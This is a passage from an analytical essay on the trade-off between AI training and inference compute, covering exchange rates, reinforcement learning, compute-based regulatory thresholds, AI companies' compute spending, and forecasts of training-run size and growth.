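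Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that more inference frequently improves results more efficiently than more RL, but it disputes how long the cost burden lasts. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year because of distillation, better chips and more concise reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

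Epoch AI also considers the evidence on RL thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 chart, and Ord's slopes are based on a few points. In one small-scale study, a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope. If that held for large models, 1 OOM of RL would be worth 1 OOM of inference, and the optimal amount of RL compute would equal lifetime inference compute instead of half of it.

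This second disagreement matters more than the first because the return on RL changes the split between training and inference. Falling prices help someone who is content with last year's capability, but the training compute needed for that capability falls too, so cheaper inference does not by itself change the split.

Ord is right that every query uses more inference compute, but Erdil's formula already includes this, since I is the total over all queries. Suppose a company starts with 1 unit each of training and lifetime inference, and wants to reach a quality that would take 30 times as much inference with the same model. If it increased only inference, it would need 31 units in total. If training and inference trade off one-to-one, it can reach the same quality with about 5.5 units of each, or 11 in total. If all extra training traded off at Ord's rate for RL, the best mix would be about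 6 units of training and 12 of inference. So even on Ord's pessimistic estimate, the company should train more when reasoning takes a lot of compute.

Pre-training may also yield larger gains than Ord expected. He wrote in 2025 that its scaling had stalled, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that pre-training loss, which does not depend on RL, falls over time for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

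### One model, many settings

After o1's release, MathiasKB asked on the forum LessWrong how much inference an o1-like model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would need to match the single answers of one trained with 10²⁶. Another user replied that there was no trade-off, because the amount of inference isn't fixed during pre-training and the developer trains the strongest model it can, then sells different amounts of inference with it.

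The setting can indeed be changed freely, but changing it affects the quality of the answers, and Erdil's derivation compares mixes of equal quality. Suppose a company used 10 zettaFLOP for training and needs 100 for lifetime inference to give its users the quality they want. Turning the setting down would make the answers worse. To keep the same quality with less inference, the company would have needed a better-trained model. At a one-to-one rate, 32 zettaFLOP of training would have reduced inference to 32. The company chooses T before it chooses the setting, and T determines how high the setting has to be.

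The same user argued more convincingly that the size of the largest available cluster determines how much a frontier developer trains. If the company in the example cannot get more than 10 zettaFLOP for training, it stays at 10 for training and 100 for inference, and a hardware limit prevents parity.

Users also run one model on many tasks, with different exchange rates. This needs only a small change to the formula. Let I₁, I₂ and so on be the lifetime inference compute for each type of task, and c₁, c₂ the OOM of inference that 1 OOM of training saves on it. Minimizing total compute then gives

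T = c₁I₁ + c₂I₂ + …

If half of all inference compute goes to tasks with an exchange-rate exponent of 0.5 and half to tasks with an exponent of 1.5, total compute is still lowest with an even split between training and inference. Parity holds even when exponents differ across tasks, as long as their average, weighted by inference compute, is near one. No one has published a measurement of that average for a real service.

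### Inference inside training

RL also makes it harder to separate training compute from inference compute. In RL, the model first generates attempts, which is inference and takes 2N FLOP per token. Updating the model on an attempt takes another 6N per token. If the developer uses every token once, a quarter of the RL compute goes to generation, and that share rises with each attempt the developer discards. Longer reasoning therefore increases the compute needed for training as well as for answering users. All of this RL compute counts as training because its purpose is to produce a model, but during generation the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

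A developer can also use heavy inference to create training data, as DeepMind did when its game-playing networks learned from their own searches. The Forethought essay describes how AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games of Go against itself, learned from them, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

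Such data is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or a factor of 27 using a weighted average that leaves out one outlying score level. The conditions for a repeated cycle are therefore in place, but public data cannot show whether companies are running one.

### Rules based on training compute

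Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. MIRI has proposed an international ban on training above 10²⁴. If inference can replace training, a model below a threshold can perform like one above it. In the Forethought essay, Ord counted each OOM of inference as 0.7 OOM of pre-training. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷.

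Ruiloba Portilla considers this worry slightly overstated, citing the exchange rate and the diminishing returns to inference. The exchange rate gives little reassurance. A rate of 1.4 OOM of inference per OOM of training is equivalent to Ord's 0.7 OOM of training per OOM of inference, and the corrected rate of 1.16 is worse for thresholds because it makes each OOM of inference worth almost 0.9 OOM of training. The diminishing returns are better evidence because they limit how much inference a model can usefully spend. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, so a 10²⁴ model could not use all four OOM. But that number has generally grown, and the data exclude repeated sampling with selection, which can extend the range when answers are easy to check.

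The cost of inference protects against widespread use more than against rare use. Ord points out that someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks, such as obtaining information about biological weapons, can afford a very high inference setting for those tasks alone.

Better training methods also weaken thresholds. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN writes that this figure includes RL and considers it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply notes that the strongest models may still have used more.

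Adding deployment compute to the threshold would be difficult, because the same model would fall above or below it depending on how someone used the model. Forethought suggests a lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. MIRI proposes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to count the tokens a model generates during RL and distinguish them from those it generates for customers.

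## What companies spend, and what forecasters can infer

AI companies rarely publish how many FLOP they use, but their accounts, some filed and some leaked, show roughly what they pay for compute. The parity argument can be tested in dollars because the formula gives training the same share of spending whatever a FLOP costs in training or in inference. The accounts separate inference compute from R&D compute, which is all compute used to develop models, including experiments, data generation and the final training runs for released models.

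| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.1 | Estimates from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 1.8 | Audited payments to Microsoft, leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 | Estimates from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.5 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 1.5 | Filed total, approximate split |
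| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 | Filed |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 | Filed |

The OpenAI figure for 2024 R&D comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The press had reported $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for a year's write-off of research compute. Epoch AI assumed a two-year write-off, so it counted $2 billion for research compute. A four-year write-off would raise the total from $5 billion to $7 billion and the ratio to almost 3.

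The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's audited accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. The table uses only what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. The $6.05 billion is a cost of revenue, and some of it may not be for inference. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) says that OpenAI also pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which accountants would normally book as a cost of revenue too. Removing 20% of $13.07 billion leaves $3.4 billion for inference and a ratio of 3.1. But Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference for paying and free users together, which would lower the ratio to 1.2. Their estimate is more than OpenAI's whole cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, so either the company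 books some inference elsewhere or the estimate is too high.

Epoch AI used a reported figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's training spending in 2025. It estimated inference spending at $2.7 billion, the 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue that remains after a reported gross margin of 40%. The total of $6.8 billion fits the company's later disclosures. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so it would have spent about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that total.

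The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If everything that did not go to serving customers was R&D, the ratio of R&D spending to spending on serving customers was above 2.

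Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is far from parity, spending 20 times as much on training as on inference. That split would minimize the cost of serving its customers only if 1 OOM of extra training compute saved 20 OOM of inference compute, and no known technique comes close. A better explanation is that Z.ai had few customers, with revenue of $27 million against expenses of $312 million, but had to train models that could compete with those of larger companies. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, so other people pay for some of the inference.

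### What counts as training

The larger companies spend roughly 1.2 to 3 times as much on R&D compute as on inference compute. But the parity argument relies on exchange rates that researchers measured by changing the training of individual models, and final training runs seem to take only a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but expects the true cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. These two figures are 4% and 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2024. OpenAI trained other models too, but even at $500 million each, it would have needed at least five runs to use half of that total.

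Whether OpenAI spent more on training or inference in 2024 depends on what counts as training. If all R&D compute counts, it spent twice as much on training as on inference, but if only one run of GPT-4.5's size counts, it spent 5 to 12 times as much on inference as on training. The ratio for all final runs is somewhere between these two, because the inference compute served several models, each with its own final run.

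Token counts also suggest that final training runs are now small compared with inference. In December 2025, Altman roughly estimated that an AI company generates 10 trillion tokens a day. A training run on 50 trillion tokens, over three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3, takes as much compute as generating 150 trillion tokens with the same model. At Altman's rate, a company would generate that many in 15 days. Smaller models probably produce many of those tokens, and reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but a leading model usually stays in service for months.

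Experiments do belong in the calculation, since they lead to better methods and better methods reduce the inference needed for a given quality. They need a separate term, though. Let E be the compute for experiments, and suppose that output is proportional to I × Tᶜ × Eᵈ, where d is the number of OOM of inference that 1 OOM of experiments saves. The lowest total compute then comes from

T = cI and E = dI

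The first condition is unchanged, so a company that spends heavily on experiments should still spend about as much on final runs as on inference if c is 1. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost $0.5 billion and its experiments $4.5 billion, its spending would have been optimal for c = 0.2 and d = 1.9. An exchange rate of 0.2 means that 5 OOM of extra training compute saves 1 OOM of inference compute, which is close to the 6-to-1 limit Villalobos and Atkinson used. Either OpenAI had nearly exhausted the savings from longer training, or something other than the cost of compute was limiting its runs. Villalobos and Atkinson did not estimate d, which would be hard to measure because one experiment can improve several later models.

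### Training comes first

A developer pays for training before it earns anything from the model, and spending is growing quickly. In any one year, it is therefore training models for next year's larger market while running inference for this year's smaller one. If spending grows g-fold a year and training comes one year before inference, a company that spends equally on the two over each model's lifetime will spend g times as much on training as on inference within each year.

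Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts g at 4 for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. If inference lags training by a year, parity over a model's lifetime would appear as a ratio of training to inference spending in the same year of 4 to 1 at Anthropic and 3 to 1 at OpenAI. The 2025 ratios were only 1.5 and 1.8, so inference spending over a model's lifetime would exceed training spending by a factor of 2.7 at Anthropic and 1.7 at OpenAI.

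OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Its inference in 2025 cost $6.05 billion going by the Microsoft payments, or $8.8 billion by Sevilla and colleagues' estimate. Training spending was therefore between 57% and 83% of the next year's inference spending, which is within a factor of two of parity.

A shorter lag needs a smaller correction. With a lag of half a year, parity would appear as the square root of g, or 1.7 to 1 for OpenAI, which is almost exactly its ratio in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 suggest that the lag can be even shorter. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release and about $4 billion on inference in the four months when it was the company's main model. The $4 billion covers all of OpenAI's products. They chose to start the R&D count after the release of o3 in April 2025, but GPT-5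 also built on earlier work, so a full count would move the ratio further towards training.

After these corrections, total R&D compute is still close to parity with inference compute. The gap between final training runs and inference widens, because the inference that follows a run uses more compute than inference in the year of the run.

### From a compute budget to a training run

Forecasters often know, or can guess, how much compute a company will have, and they can use parity to make a first estimate of how large a model it could train. Anthropic's compute budget for 2025 was about $6.8 billion, so parity would put about $3.4 billion into training. If a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and $3.4 billion buys about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

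This estimate covers all R&D compute. If the largest run takes 4% to 10% of it, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI, the estimate for that run is 1.0 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1 to 1.4 OOM lower. Using Anthropic's estimated training share of 60% instead of 50% would change the result by only a fifth. The share that goes to experiments is therefore a much larger source of error than the assumption of parity.

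In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which lets us test estimates based on its budget. Anthropic would have trained many of those models on its 2025 budget. A forecaster who assumed that half of that budget went into one run would have overestimated the training compute of most of the models by a factor of at least 24. Excluding the compute used for experiments brings the estimate to within a factor of about two of the 10²⁶ limit. The actual runs could be far below that limit, and the strongest models may have exceeded it, so we can clearly conclude only that the first estimate was much too high.

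Forecasters can also be wrong about whether training compute will rise or fall, as happened with GPT-5. OpenAI's R&D compute roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so forecasters who assumed that the largest run grows with the budget would have expected GPT-5 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less. New methods of post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to reason, had allowed OpenAI to cut pre-training roughly tenfold at the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

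OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time, while competitors were already taking customers. OpenAI therefore moved money from the final training run to experiments. A smaller model also needs less compute for inference, in line with Erdil's argument, but Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered to OpenAI.

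In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute for the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon make up a large part of each run. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

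### Train once, deploy many

Forecasts of economic growth use the exchange rate in another way. In *Train Once, Deploy Many*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI argue that AI produces increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling compute more than doubles output. A company can afford to spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because it can run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while one copy runs on a few dozen.

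In this argument, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, with c around 1 but quite uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu's example sets c at 1 and starts with 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference. Doubling either one raises total compute from 2 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and doubles output. Doubling both raises the total to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and quadruples output.

The conclusion holds for any positive exchange rate c. Increasing both training and inference h-fold multiplies output by h¹⁺ᶜ, so doubling both would still multiply output by 2.3 if c were 0.2, the value that would make OpenAI's final runs in 2024 optimal. The trade-off also doesn't have to work over an unlimited range, because the ratio of training to inference stays the same when a company increases both together.

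This has limits, because the compute per unit of output falls with each increase, and no model could produce a token with less than about 1 FLOP. Well before that point, more training may stop improving performance at a given task. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out prices, which would fall if AI produced much more of the same thing.

To show what increasing returns could do to growth, they describe an economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses all of them to make more. If K is the stock of chips, half of which go to training, and c is 1, then

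dK/dt = ½KT and dT/dt = ½K

When K and T both start at 1, these equations have an exact solution, K = (T² + 1)/2. The first doubling of the chip stock takes 1.05 units of time, the second 0.65 and the third 0.43, and the stock becomes infinite after 3.14 units. In this solution, training compute eventually grows by a factor of only about 1.4 each time the chip stock doubles. The essay describes training compute as doubling too, which implies faster acceleration. The model ignores chips wearing out and assumes that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, so it illustrates a mechanism but can't be used to predict dates.

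### Demand and capacity

A shortage of chips would test whether companies can replace inference with training as demand grows. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The lower figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, typical of agents working on long tasks, and the higher is for requests with 8,000. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

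At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows by a factor of 2.9 a year. Even if all requests were short and demand was at the top of its range, capacity would be five times demand, and demand would catch up in about a year and a half. For long requests, demand may already have been larger than capacity.

This comparison holds the model fixed, but in Erdil's argument developers adjust it. At a one-to-one exchange rate, they can meet a tenfold rise in demand with only √10, or 3.2, times as much compute for training and for inference, because each query then needs about a third as much compute as before. Capacity growth of 3.4-fold would be just enough. The match is partly luck, since both growth rates are uncertain and Epoch AI does not know how large the models behind current demand are. The calculation also assumes constant quality, and better answers or longer reasoning would take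 more compute.

Revenue is easier to observe than tokens, but it is a poor guide to inference compute. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, but its compute costs were only four times as high. A forecaster who assumed compute grows in line with revenue would have overestimated the increase by a factor of almost four. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to $0.48.

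*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs rose again to 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its long-term contracts. The higher cost is consistent with a shortage. It also makes spending a less reliable measure of compute, because part of the quarter's bill of almost $10 billion reflects higher chip prices.
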